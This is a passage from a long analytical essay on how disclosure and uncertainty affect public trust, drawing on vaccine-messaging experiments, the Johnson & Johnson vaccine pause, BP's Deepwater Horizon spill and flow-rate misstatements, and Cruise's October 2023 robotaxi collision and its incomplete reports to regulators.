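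Learning about drawbacks made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and encouraged belief in conspiracy theories. Stedtnitz and colleagues interpret the results as showing that stating the drawbacks reduced willingness barely more than vague reassurance did.

An authority with bad news must therefore choose between winning acceptance of a vaccine now and keeping the public's trust later, but vague reassurance achieves neither. Some of the lost acceptance is also hard to count as harm done by frankness, because people who read about the drawbacks were considering a worse vaccine, and some had good reason to hesitate. Petersen argues that authorities can still reason with such people by explaining why the vaccine is worth having anyway.

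Readers of the vague messages reacted almost as if they had read the bad news, which is roughly what unravelling predicts. By contrast, receivers in Jin and colleagues' disclosure game were much less suspicious when a sender showed them nothing. An evasive word like "acceptable" may put people on their guard more than silence does, because it shows that the speaker withheld specific information. Or people may simply dislike vague writing.

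A message can be one-sided without being vague. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), Kerr, Schneider and colleagues started from a persuasive text on Britain's National Health Service website that described the vaccines simply as safe and effective. They wrote a balanced version that presented vaccination as a personal choice, gave figures for effectiveness and side effects, admitted uncertainties and corrected likely misunderstandings. In April 2021 they recruited 2,928 British adults who had not yet had a Covid-19 vaccine. Each read the persuasive text, the balanced version or a third version with only a few of the changes.

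Participants rated the trustworthiness of the persuasive text at 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the balanced one at 5.39, a difference that could easily be chance. The two texts also left them equally willing to be vaccinated. But participants who had started out negative or neutral about the vaccines, the people a vaccination campaign most needs to reach, trusted the balanced text more. It also made them less angry and less inclined to argue back. Only the most enthusiastic 14% trusted the persuasive text slightly more, and they trusted both texts a great deal.

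Their second experiment, about a new nuclear power plant, shows why an organisation might still prefer a one-sided message. Readers trusted the persuasive text less than the balanced one, yet supported nuclear power more strongly after reading it. A government that wants a power station approved this year might accept less trust in return for more support, particularly if the loss of trust would mainly affect a later government. Nobody told the participants afterwards what the persuasive text had left out, so the experiment measured the benefit of a one-sided message but not the effect of readers discovering the omissions.

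Reassuring messages can also include the facts. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* describes a trial with 8,998 participants in which adding the words "very low risk" beside the numerical risk of side effects raised willingness to be vaccinated by three percentage points. Because participants saw the number too, they could judge whether the label was accurate.

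### When the official turns out to be wrong

Unlike the experiments above, the one in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) included a later setback. In November 2020, 328 British adults imagined a government health representative announcing a vaccine on the news. Half read a confident announcement, in which the official confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective, said there was "a very good chance" that it would work for them, and promised that the government would be able to lift its restrictions. The other half read that the vaccine was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that the government "may" be able to lift restrictions.

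Everyone then read that a week had passed and that the latest and most reliable research put the vaccine's effectiveness nearer to 40%. Participants answered the same questions on five-point scales before and after this news. The table gives the advantage of the uncertain announcement in standard deviations.

| Measure | After the announcement | After the contradicting research |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the official | about 0 | 0.34 |
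| Confidence in the official | about 0 | 0.38 |
| Belief that the vaccine works | about 0 | 0.22 |
| Intention to be vaccinated | about 0 | 0.20 |

The last figure, taken alone, could be due to chance. But intentions and trust both fell reliably further in the group that had read the confident announcement. For each measure, the difference between the two groups' falls was 0.34 standard deviations, conventionally a small to moderate effect.

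Trust fell after both the confident and the uncertain announcements. The published test statistics imply that it fell about 1.6 times as far after the confident one, if the two groups were equal in size. In that case, admitting uncertainty would have prevented a little over a third of the loss. Being wrong did more damage than sounding too sure, as it did for the advisers who guessed strangers' weights.

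The cautious official was wrong too, since 40% is below the 50% to 70% range. That makes the caveat's protection look more impressive, because it helped even though it hadn't gone far enough. But the new figure was 20 points below the confident official's estimate and only 10 points below the cautious official's range, so the cautious official may have kept more trust by being less wrong. The two announcements also differed in several ways, including the promise about restrictions, and the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

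Participants also did not learn that the official had known about the lower figure, so the experiment measures the damage from overpromising, but not any additional damage from withholding the figure.

Stedtnitz and colleagues ran a larger and cleaner version with 2,165 British adults in December 2020. Every group saw the same central estimate of either a vaccine's effectiveness or its risk of serious side effects. Some also saw a range around the estimate, with or without an explanation for the uncertainty. An update then moved the estimate to the worse end of that range, which for side effects meant a rise from 2 to 6 in 10,000.

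Adding the range did not initially make people less willing to be vaccinated. After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were reliably more willing than those who had seen only the central estimate. The result for side effects was in the same direction but fell just short of statistical significance. People who had seen a range were also more likely to describe the new figure as what they had expected, which may explain why the range helped.

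The benefit was modest, however. Seeing a range made little difference to how safe or effective people thought the vaccine was after the update. The update itself lowered willingness to be vaccinated by only 0.14 points on a seven-point scale across the whole sample, so there was not much damage to prevent. The figures came from the vaccine's manufacturer, but Stedtnitz and colleagues asked about trust in vaccine manufacturers only before showing them, so they could not tell whether the bad news changed that trust. Their experiment therefore supports Batteux and colleagues' finding about vaccination, but the evidence for the finding about trust still comes from only 328 people.

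### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust at the start?

In most of the laboratory experiments on advisers, the cautious speaker started at a disadvantage, but the cautious official in Batteux and colleagues' experiment did not. One likely reason is that the official gave a range and explained it. Batteux and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a hypothetical pandemic in which the communicator instead said things like "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be". Participants were less trusting and less willing to be vaccinated than after a more certain message.

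Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, compared verbal and numerical expressions of uncertainty in four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. The texts covered contested subjects such as climate change and immigration. According to Stedtnitz and colleagues' summary, describing uncertainty in words lowered trust in both the figures and their source, while giving a numerical range did not. However, a larger survey experiment with 10,519 participants, by Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found that a range around Covid-19 statistics may slightly reduce trust in the number. The range had no effect on trust in the source, which is the more important result for an organisation worried about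 its credibility.

Giving a range probably does so little harm to credibility because it shows that the speaker knows how large the uncertainty is. People who are told "between 50% and 70%" know how wrong the estimate might be, which they would have to guess if told only "we are not sure."

American evidence is less encouraging. Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, ran five survey experiments on Covid-19 science with more than 6,000 people. Emphasising the uncertainty of projections eroded trust in some contexts, while playing it down could increase short-term support for science-based policies. Participants also reacted badly when they learned that an outcome was worse than scientists had estimated. An agency may therefore lose support immediately if it hedges, but it may also lose support if it openly corrects itself.

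But Kreps and Kriner also found that a reversal could cancel some of the early gain from playing down uncertainty, or even reduce trust in science. Batteux and colleagues broadly agree with them about what happens after a reversal, but the two teams differ on whether caution does any harm beforehand. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The American experiments concerned projections and forecasting models rather than a vaccine, and they took place when the parties were fighting over the pandemic. Vaccination was much less of a party issue in Britain. An American who heard that scientists were unsure had probably also heard a politician use that uncertainty against them.

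How much an agency loses by admitting uncertainty also depends on whether the uncertainty is real. Until 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, told the public that there was no link between vaccines and autism, in line with the scientific consensus. That year it began to emphasise that a link could not be ruled out. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the old version, the new version or neither. Those who read the new version thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the agency less.

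Needless doubt thus reduced both acceptance of the vaccine and trust in the agency. An agency misleads people when it sounds either more or less certain than the evidence justifies. The researchers recommend that authorities match the uncertainty they express to the whole body of evidence. This advice is sound but hard to follow early in an epidemic, when experts may disagree about how much the evidence shows. British officials, for example, thought they were matching the evidence when they called the risk from beef remote.

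### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On 13 April 2021 the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration, which licenses vaccines in the United States, recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson Covid-19 vaccine. They had received six reports of a rare and severe type of blood clot. They lifted the pause on 23 April and added a warning. The authorities announced this setback quickly and themselves, although doing so frightened some people off a vaccine they had been recommending.

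Confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell within days of the FDA pause. Hogberg (2021), in *Public confidence in Johnson & Johnson vaccine plummets after FDA pause*, reports a YouGov poll in which the share of people who thought it very or somewhat safe fell from 52% to 37%. Among unvaccinated adults who wanted a vaccine, SurveyMonkey's *Poll* found that 47% were willing to take Johnson & Johnson's on the day before the pause and 19% were willing afterwards.

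The pause seems to have caused little spillover, meaning loss of trust in a whole industry because of one member's conduct. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, surveyed two groups of unvaccinated adults in the second half of April, 557 people in all. Nearly half of each group said that the pause had lowered their confidence in the safety of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. But about two thirds reported no change in their confidence in Covid-19 vaccines generally, and about three quarters reported no change in their intention to get the Pfizer-BioNTech or Moderna vaccine.

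Polls disagree somewhat about how many people the Johnson & Johnson pause put off vaccination altogether. CNN (2021) reported a survey by the health research organisation KFF in which about one in five unvaccinated adults said the pause had changed their minds about getting a vaccine. The COVID-19 Consortium for Understanding the Public's Policy Preferences Across States found no evidence, in *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause*, that the pause had affected vaccination intentions. Both findings could be right, because people who had never wanted a vaccine may have named the pause as a reason when an interviewer offered it, and people whom the pause reassured may have offset those it frightened. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, which used surveys from before, during and after the pause, found that the share of unvaccinated people who were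 hesitant was already rising before the pause and levelled off afterwards. It also found that people's reactions depended on how much they already trusted the health authorities.

Like beef sales in 1996, these figures don't directly measure credibility, since many people who turned against the vaccine had probably believed the agencies' warning. The Societal Experts Action Network's *COVID-19 Survey Summary* (2021) reports that a vast majority of Americans thought the government had acted responsibly in recommending the pause. This is a better sign of credibility, although people who approved of the decision would not necessarily believe the government's next statement.

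People seem to have accepted the agencies' warning about the vaccine more readily than their later decision to allow it again. In the KFF survey of 15 to 29 April, only 46% of adults were at least somewhat confident that the vaccine was safe, and KFF (2021) found no significant change in views of its safety after the pause ended. However, interviewing stopped six days after the agencies lifted the pause, and they had not declared the vaccine free of risk, so people could believe them and still be cautious.

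The pause also shows how vague wording can do harm. The CDC's web page mentioned "a small number of reports" of the clots, and Mishra and Dexter asked people who had read the information to guess the number. Among those with neutral or negative views of the vaccines, 69% guessed 100 or more, compared with 47% in the other group. The true number was six. By leaving out this reassuring figure, the agency let many readers imagine far more cases.

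Since the agencies announced the clots themselves, the case can't show what would have happened if they had kept quiet and a newspaper had found out. It suggests that people can lose confidence in one product without giving up on similar ones, at least when authorities explain that the problem concerns that product and alternatives are available.

### From a single session to several years

In the experiments that included bad news, the first announcement, the correction and the loss of trust all took place in one short session. Batteux and colleagues told participants that a week had passed, and Stedtnitz and colleagues separated the two stages with demographic questions. These experiments show that the wording of a first announcement can change the immediate reaction to a contradiction, but they did not measure how people feel a year later.

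The gap of 0.34 standard deviations in trust might fade. If it halved every month, it would be about 0.04 after three months, too small for most surveys to detect. Or it might grow, because an authority that overclaims once will probably do so again, and people could find each correction harder to forgive than the last. Participants also saw both statements within minutes of each other. Outside an experiment, many people would have forgotten whether the official said "60%" or "between 50% and 70%", although a journalist or a political opponent might remind them.

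The participants were not typical either. In Batteux and colleagues' sample, the average age was 35, about two thirds of people had a degree, and trust in the government's handling of the pandemic was already low, at 2.13 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who trust a government more have more trust to lose, but they may also be readier to forgive it. Everyone also stated an intention about an imaginary vaccine, so their answers had no consequences for them.

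Evidence from outside the laboratory covers longer periods but is worse at identifying causes. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them about Covid-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of those felt that key information had been missing. The short experiments can't detect this kind of lasting, wider damage. But the survey included only hesitant people and relied on their own explanations, and people who distrust vaccines for other reasons may blame the official messages.

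*Major study suggests transparent communication is key to vaccine uptake* (Joi, 2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that followed 1.1 million people and recorded whether they were eventually vaccinated. Most hesitancy reflected concrete concerns, such as safety and novelty, which faded as evidence accumulated, and many hesitant people were later vaccinated. This weakens the case for one-sided messages, because some people who are put off at first by a frank message may be waiting for more evidence, although in an epidemic people can die while they wait.

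A convincing test of lasting trust would have to follow the same people from a real announcement, through a correction, to the next vaccination campaign. Health authorities could send different but equally truthful messages to different regions and compare how many people got the booster. But they could not ethically send some regions a message they knew to be overconfident, so the study would lack the comparison most relevant to credibility.

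## BP before and after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill

Some American cities saw much more of BP's environmental advertising than others in the decade before the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Researchers have used this difference to test whether favourable messages protect an organisation after a setback or make things worse, as overconfidence did in the laboratory. This was not a planned experiment, but it followed real customers for eight months, whereas most of the vaccine experiments lasted a single session.

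Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2014), in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, write that BP campaigned from 2000 to 2008 under the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", with a green and yellow sun as its new logo. In one television advertisement, BP asked whether business could "be a force for good" and answered, "We think so". In a 2008 survey, a third of respondents considered BP a green brand, and they ranked it the greenest of the major oil companies. By then an explosion at a BP refinery in Texas had killed workers and a BP pipeline had leaked in Alaska, but the advertising seems to have impressed people more than the accidents did. BP companies pleaded guilty to crimes over both accidents, according to the Department of Justice and BP's *Joint Memorandum in Support of Proposed Guilty Plea* (2013).

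The slogan suggested that BP took unusual care, but it didn't rule out a spill. That made the reassurance vague and hard to disprove.

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico until engineers closed the well on 15 July. A federal judge later found that BP's gross negligence had caused the disaster (Elliott, 2015).

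### Prices and sales at BP stations

Barrage and colleagues compared BP petrol stations with stations of other brands in postcodes that had no BP station. They had prices from 5,526 stations and sales from 4,997 for January 2009 to December 2010. For each station they subtracted the local wholesale price from the pump price, so that a change in the cost of petrol would not be mistaken for a reaction to BP. During the spill, this margin rose by 5.6 cents a gallon at the comparison stations and by 4.5 cents at BP stations, so they attribute a loss of 1.1 cents a gallon in BP stations' margins to the spill.

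The sales figures cover only purchases made with fleet cards, which are fuel cards for business and public vehicles. The table shows how BP stations did relative to the comparison stations in each full month after the blowout.

| Month in 2010 | Change in price, cents a gallon | Change in fleet-card sales |
|---|---|---|
| May | −2.9 | −4.2% |
| June | −1.5 | −7.5% |
| July | −0.3 (could be chance) | −5.3% |
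| August | −1.4 | −6.7% |
| September | +0.5 (could be chance) | −1.1% (could be chance) |
| October | −0.7 | −2.5% |
| November | +0.1 (could be chance) | −3.9% |
| December | −0.7 | −4.8% |

The fall in May was about 18% of a typical station's margin of 16.3 cents. Prices had mostly recovered by the autumn, but sales were still clearly lower in December, when the data end, so the study can't show how long customers stayed away. Its estimates may also be slightly too large or too small for BP's immediate neighbours. Adding rival stations in the same postcodes to the comparison reduced the average price loss from 1.1 to 0.7 cents, probably because those rivals had cut their prices to match BP's.

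### Did the advertising soften the blow?

BP may have advertised most in places where people already liked it, and those people might have forgiven the spill anyway. To address this, Barrage and colleagues used differences in advertising that came from the election calendar. Political campaigns buy up advertising space, so BP advertised less in cities that held more elections for mayor, governor and senator between 2000 and 2008. Most of these election dates are fixed by law years ahead and have no obvious connection to what local drivers think of BP.

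By this estimate, an extra $3.6 million of BP advertising in a city (one standard deviation) reduced the price loss by 1.44 cents a gallon. That would cancel nearly all of the average loss, which this analysis put at 1.5 cents rather than 1.1. But the estimate is imprecise, with a published margin of error running from almost nothing to nearly 3 cents. A simple comparison of cities that doesn't use the election calendar gives a reduction only about a quarter as large.

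The advertising had no detectable effect on fleet-card sales. BP stations may have kept customers by cutting prices further where the company had advertised less, or fleet drivers may not be typical of the motorists for whom stations set prices. The advertising may also have given BP longer-lasting protection. Independent dealers own or lease most American petrol stations, and they can change brands when a contract ends. BP's share of stations fell by about 6% after the spill in areas with little earlier advertising, but did not detectably fall in areas with more. Barrage and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since they couldn't account for everything BP and its competitors did in those months.

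BP also advertised heavily during the spill, but allowing for this barely changed the result. Familiarity with the name might have helped BP as much as its environmental message did, so the researchers separated corporate advertising from advertisements for local stations and their shops. Corporate advertising protected prices more in postcodes with many hybrid cars and other signs of environmental concern, where one would expect people to feel most betrayed. In the other postcodes, it was associated with slightly larger price losses, though that result could easily be due to chance.

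Elections crowd out other oil companies' advertising as well as BP's, so part of the difference between cities may come from how much Shell or Exxon advertising drivers had seen. Because the study only compares cities with one another, it would also miss any harm the campaign did to BP everywhere. For example, national news programmes could have turned drivers against BP by mocking "Beyond Petroleum" during the spill, even in cities that had seen few of the advertisements. The study shows that more local advertising probably helped BP, but not that the campaign as a whole left BP better off.

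### Five thousand barrels a day

On 24 April the Coast Guard and BP said that up to 1,000 barrels of oil a day were escaping. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a staff draft from the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, found that this figure apparently came from BP without supporting documents.

Two days later, a government scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) sent the responders a one-page note estimating the flow at 5,000 barrels a day. He called the estimate very rough, and it left out one of the two known leaks. He meant it as a warning that the flow was several times the official figure. The Coast Guard adopted his number, which remained the official estimate for a month. His caveats were lost, much as those of the British working party on mad cow disease had been.

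BP repeated the figure to investors in three filings between 29 April and 4 May. According to the SEC (2012), by the first two filings BP already had at least five calculations or data sets that indicated a higher figure, and no evidence it held suggested that 5,000 was the best estimate or an upper limit.

| Date in 2010 | Source | Barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Coast Guard and BP, in public | up to 1,000 |
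| 28 April | Coast Guard, from the NOAA note | up to 5,000 |
| 29 April to 4 May | BP, in filings to investors | about 5,000 |
| 29 April to 4 May | BP's internal data, unpublished | possibly as high as 146,000 |
| Mid-May | Three outside scientists, from a BP video | 10,000 to 50,000 |
| 27 May | Government's Flow Rate Technical Group | at least 11,000 |
| 2 August | The same group's official estimate | 52,700 to 62,200 |

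The filing of 4 May is a clear example of selective disclosure. In it, BP said that accurate estimates were difficult and that NOAA's current estimates suggested some 5,000 barrels a day. NOAA's scientist had produced that number, but investors could not know that BP's own data suggested a much higher rate. BP's highest internal figure turned out to be more than double the later official estimate, so publishing it alone would have misled people in the other direction. BP could have given the range and explained why it was so wide. In the vaccine experiments, giving a numerical range did little or no harm to trust in the source.

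BP went further in a letter to a committee of the House of Representatives on 24 May. It later admitted that the letter had "falsely suggested" that 5,000 barrels a day was the most scientifically informed judgment and that later estimates agreed with it. Judge Carl Barbier quotes this admission in *In re Oil Spill by the Oil Rig "Deepwater Horizon"* (2015), his ruling on the size of the spill, and writes that there is "no dispute that BP lied" about the amount of oil. In his court, BP itself argued that the flow had reached between 24,900 and 34,900 barrels a day by mid-May, about five to seven times the figure in its letter to Congress.

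The low figure was also bound to be proved wrong eventually. At 5,000 barrels a day, the well would have released 430,000 barrels in 86 days, but responders collected 810,000 barrels of oil before it reached the sea. Barbier found that another 3.19 million barrels had reached the Gulf, which implies a total of about 4.0 million. The Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* gives a higher government estimate of 4.9 million, with an uncertainty of about 10%.

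BP had a financial reason to prefer a low estimate of the spill, since the maximum civil fine rose with every barrel. After Barbier's ruling, Chemistry World put the maximum at $13.7 billion, or about $4,300 a barrel.

### The guilty plea and the settlement

BP at first denied deliberately understating the flow. The Huffington Post's *Department Of Justice Investigates BP For Faulty Oil Spill Estimates* (2011) reports BP's defence that the leak was extremely hard to measure and that the government was equally responsible for the early estimates. There was some truth in this, given where the 5,000 figure came from. But in November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to 14 criminal charges, including obstruction of Congress. This put BP in the same position as the tax accountant in Kim and colleagues' study, whom students trusted less if she had denied a charge and then turned out to be guilty.

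According to the Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony Manslaughter*, the company admitted that, through a senior executive, it had withheld documents from Congress, manipulated internal estimates to make the flow look smaller and held back data that contradicted the public figure. Meanwhile, its engineers were using better methods and getting much higher results. The other charges were 11 counts of manslaughter and two environmental offences. In January 2013, a court imposed a total penalty of $4 billion, then the largest in an American criminal case.

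Energy Voice reports that a judge threw out the charge that the executive himself had obstructed Congress, and that he denied having worked backwards to match the government's low figure. A jury then acquitted him of lying to investigators. A company may plead guilty to avoid the risk of a trial, so its plea is weaker evidence of any one person's intentions than of what the company's documents contained.

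BP separately paid $525 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had misled investors. In a statement carried by Oil & Gas 360, the company stressed that the SEC's case was based on three reports filed within one week. But when the SEC announced the settlement, it noted that BP had never corrected the reports and that its executives had dismissed higher outside estimates as scaremongering.

The penalties give a rough idea of what the concealment cost BP. Legal Planet's *More on BP's guilty plea* (2012) points out that the fines for manslaughter and obstruction totaled only $6 million. If all 12 counts carried the same maximum, the fine for misleading Congress was $500,000. With the SEC settlement, the concealment cost about $525.5 million, or 12% of the $4.525 billion that BP agreed to pay that day. The rest was for the deaths and the damage. These penalties don't measure how much credibility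 BP lost, and no comparable figures separate customers' response to the concealment from their response to the deaths and damage.

The authorities also showed more directly that they no longer trusted BP's statements. The plea agreement required BP to have an ethics monitor to improve its "future candor" with the government, as well as a safety monitor and an independent auditor. It also barred BP from mentioning the agreement in its advertising.

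### Who believed the figure?

BP's misstatements had little effect on what the responders did. Barbier found no proof that the misstatements had delayed the closing of the well. Marcia McNutt, who led the government's flow-rate group, testified that nobody in the government had any confidence in the estimate of 5,000 barrels a day. Her testimony is unusually direct evidence of what officials believed, although they had reason to say afterwards that they had not been fooled.

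If she was right, the government spent a month publishing a number that its own experts doubted. The inquiry's staff thought this damaged the government's credibility too, because people concluded that the government was either "not fully competent" or "not fully candid". PBS reports that the government was also slow to release the upper limits of its scientists' later estimates. The staff warned that people who stop trusting flow rates may also stop believing that beaches and seafood are safe.

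### Goodwill as insurance, or hypocrisy?

Barrage and colleagues interpret their results with a theory from Minor and Morgan (2011), who describe a good reputation as insurance. When something goes wrong, people ask whether the company was careless or unlucky, and those who already think well of it are more likely to blame bad luck.

Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of a spill and a careless one has a 5% chance. After a spill, someone who had been 80% sure that BP was careful would be 44% sure, a drop of 36 points. Someone who had been 50% sure would be 17% sure, a drop of 33 points. These numbers are invented, but they show that goodwill doesn't necessarily reduce the fall in belief, even though the person with more goodwill remains more confident in BP after the spill.

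The rival theory is that a company suffers more for a failure that contradicts its own claims, because it looks hypocritical. In the calculation, both people learn the same thing from the spill, so the admirer can never end up trusting BP less than the sceptic does. That can happen only if the advertising changes what people learn from the spill. A spill makes a company that advertised its care for the environment look dishonest as well as careless, and people may then doubt everything else it says.

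The best evidence for the insurance theory is that prices were higher at BP stations in heavily advertised areas. If the hypocrisy effect had dominated, losses should have been steeper there. The best evidence for the hypocrisy theory comes from laboratory experiments in which people rated confident advisers who were wrong below unsure advisers who were wrong. Those advisers had made precise claims that participants could check within minutes. The "Beyond Petroleum" slogan was more like the confident manner of the job candidates in Tenney and colleagues' work, who kept much of their advantage when viewers couldn't connect that manner to the task that went badly.

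Both theories can hold for the same company because different audiences judge different statements. Motorists had seen vague advertising from before the spill. Prosecutors and the SEC had a specific number that BP had given them or its investors during the spill, and they could demand the documents that contradicted it. They also rely on companies' figures to do their work, while motorists can buy fuel from BP without believing what it says. Ed Markey (2012), the representative whose subcommittee BP had misled, titled his response to the plea "BP Lied to the American People, Lied to Me".

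However, the authorities punished BP for deception, not for the slogan, so their severity is evidence about deception rather than hypocrisy. Motorists may not have been forgiving the deception either, since BP admitted it only in November 2012, almost two years after the station data end. Drivers in 2010 could have read that the official estimate had risen more than tenfold, but not that BP had manipulated its own estimate.

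### Buying petrol and believing BP

Petrol sales, like beef sales during the mad cow crisis, measure purchases rather than belief. A driver may stop at a BP station because it is on the way home or has the shortest queue. The price cut in May saved 29 cents on a ten-gallon fill, which was hardly enough to change opinions of BP but perhaps enough to decide between two stations on the same road. Some drivers may also have wanted to avoid hurting the local dealer, who had nothing to do with the well.

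Sales could also have fallen because people were angry about the 11 deaths and the polluted coast, even if they believed BP's account. The recovery in prices may reflect fading attention more than returning trust. Google searches for "oil spill" peaked on 4 June, a day after BP began broadcasting an apology, and the largest losses in price and sales came in May and June.

The American Economic Association, summarising the study, writes that the campaign "buffered the company's reputation". The data support only the narrower claim that it buffered the price of BP's petrol. Researchers would have needed surveys from before and after the spill to find out whether the campaign also protected BP's credibility. The surveys would have asked people in cities where BP advertised heavily, and in cities where it advertised little, whether they believed BP's statements about safety.

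## Cruise and the San Francisco robotaxi collision of October 2023

Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors (GM), advertised with precise figures, whereas BP's green slogan was too vague for any single accident to disprove. In the summer of 2023 Cruise took out a full page in the New York Times and several local newspapers under the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". InsideEVs' *Cruise Ad Saying Humans Are Terrible Drivers Draws Criticism From Former NHTSA Head* reports that the advertisement put the number of Americans killed in crashes the year before at 42,795 and claimed that Cruise's cars had been the primary contributor in 92% fewer collisions. Joan Claybrook, a former head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency), criticised it. KSFO's *Despite All the Problems, Cruise and Waymo Say You're the Terrible Driver*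 reports that Cruise and its rival Waymo were both waiting for permission to expand in San Francisco at the time.

### The figures behind the advertisement

The 92% figure came from Cruise's first million driverless miles. In IoT World Today's *GM's Cruise Reveals Its Driverless Safety Record*, a Cruise vice president said the cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a similar environment, 92% fewer as the primary contributor and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. University of Michigan researchers later worked with GM and Virginia Tech to develop a better benchmark from 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco, excluding roads with speed limits above 35 mph. Cruise claimed 65% fewer collisions overall against this benchmark, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Ride Hail Study Highlights Safety of Self-Driving Taxis*.

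A million miles of driving provides some evidence about minor collisions but almost none about deaths. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 42,795 deaths is about one for every 75 million miles. Average human drivers would have about a 99% chance of driving a million miles without a death. Readers who saw the death toll beside the 92% figure could easily have thought that Cruise had shown its cars would prevent most of those deaths.

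The 92% figure also covered only collisions for which Cruise's cars were mainly to blame, so it would probably have excluded the worst accident in the company's history, which another car caused.

### Twenty feet

Much of what is publicly known about that accident comes from an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's utilities commission that January, together with an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors.

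At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossing Fifth Street at Market Street against a red light paused in the path of a Nissan. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane, and its driver fled. The Cruise car hit her at nearly 19 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it set off again with her underneath, reached almost 8 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.

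Exponent traced the second movement to the car's software, which had registered the impact as a side collision and was programmed to respond by pulling over out of traffic. Cruise had programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet in search of a safe place to stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not treat that lane as a stopping place. The car stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others.

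Exponent thought that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but found that an alert human would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise's statistics couldn't reveal this weakness, because they counted collisions and not what the cars did afterwards. The accident also did little to refute those statistics, since it was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Later that month Hull and Welch (2023) reported that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, was still telling analysts that Cruise's cars had "far fewer collisions than human drivers".

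### What Cruise knew and whom it told

Early news reports did not mention the Nissan, partly because the fire department had left it out of its statement. Cruise's managers spent the night trying to correct this.

| Time | Inside Cruise | What Cruise told outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October, 9:32 p.m. | Receives a 14-second video that ends before the dragging | |
| 3 October, 12:53 a.m. | Press staff do not yet know about the dragging | Issues a press release about the Nissan's role |
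| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer posts in a channel with 77 colleagues that the car drove on after stopping | |
| 6:00 to 6:45 a.m. | More than 100 staff, then senior leaders, discuss the dragging; staff get the full 45-second video | Leaves its press statement unchanged |
| 10:30 a.m. | Staff have prepared an answer about the second movement | Briefs NHTSA without mentioning the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | | Briefs the state motor vehicle department without mentioning it |
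| About 12:30 p.m. | Engineers show managers a chart of the car's movements | Phones the state utilities commission without mentioning it |
| 1:40 p.m. | | Sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | | Sends NHTSA a written report that omits the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | | Shows city officials the full video and confirms the dragging when they ask |

Cruise gave reporters the least information. It showed them a video that ended before its own car hit the woman, and told them the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The staff who drafted this sentence did not know about the dragging. Their colleagues kept using it into the afternoon, and by then senior communications staff did know. Several news outlets published it.

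Like the Three Mile Island utility's statement, the sentence could be defended as literally true, since the car did stop for a fraction of a second. But no reporter could have guessed from it that the car had then driven off with a woman underneath. Quinn Emanuel called the sentence inaccurate. A Cruise lawyer finally objected to it on 13 October.

On the first morning, Cruise's leaders had considered correcting their public statement. One person told the investigators that they decided against it because "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". But a correction after a few hours would have been easy to explain, since they had only just received the full video. On 5 October a Forbes reporter asked about the dragging, which he had heard about from a local politician. Cruise chose not to answer, to avoid another round of news coverage, and Forbes published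 the story the next day.

### A video without a commentary

Cruise planned to play the full video for the regulators and answer their questions. While preparing for the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and her colleagues drafted an explanation in case anyone asked about it. The engineer presenting the video had trouble with his home internet connection, and the picture kept freezing or going blank. At least two participants recalled that he also paused the video after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. No one from Cruise told the regulators what they had missed.

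The written report that followed also left out the dragging, although NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the report, and more senior staff approved it. In a second report on 10 October, Cruise said there were no updates. It first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November, after GM had pressed it to do so.

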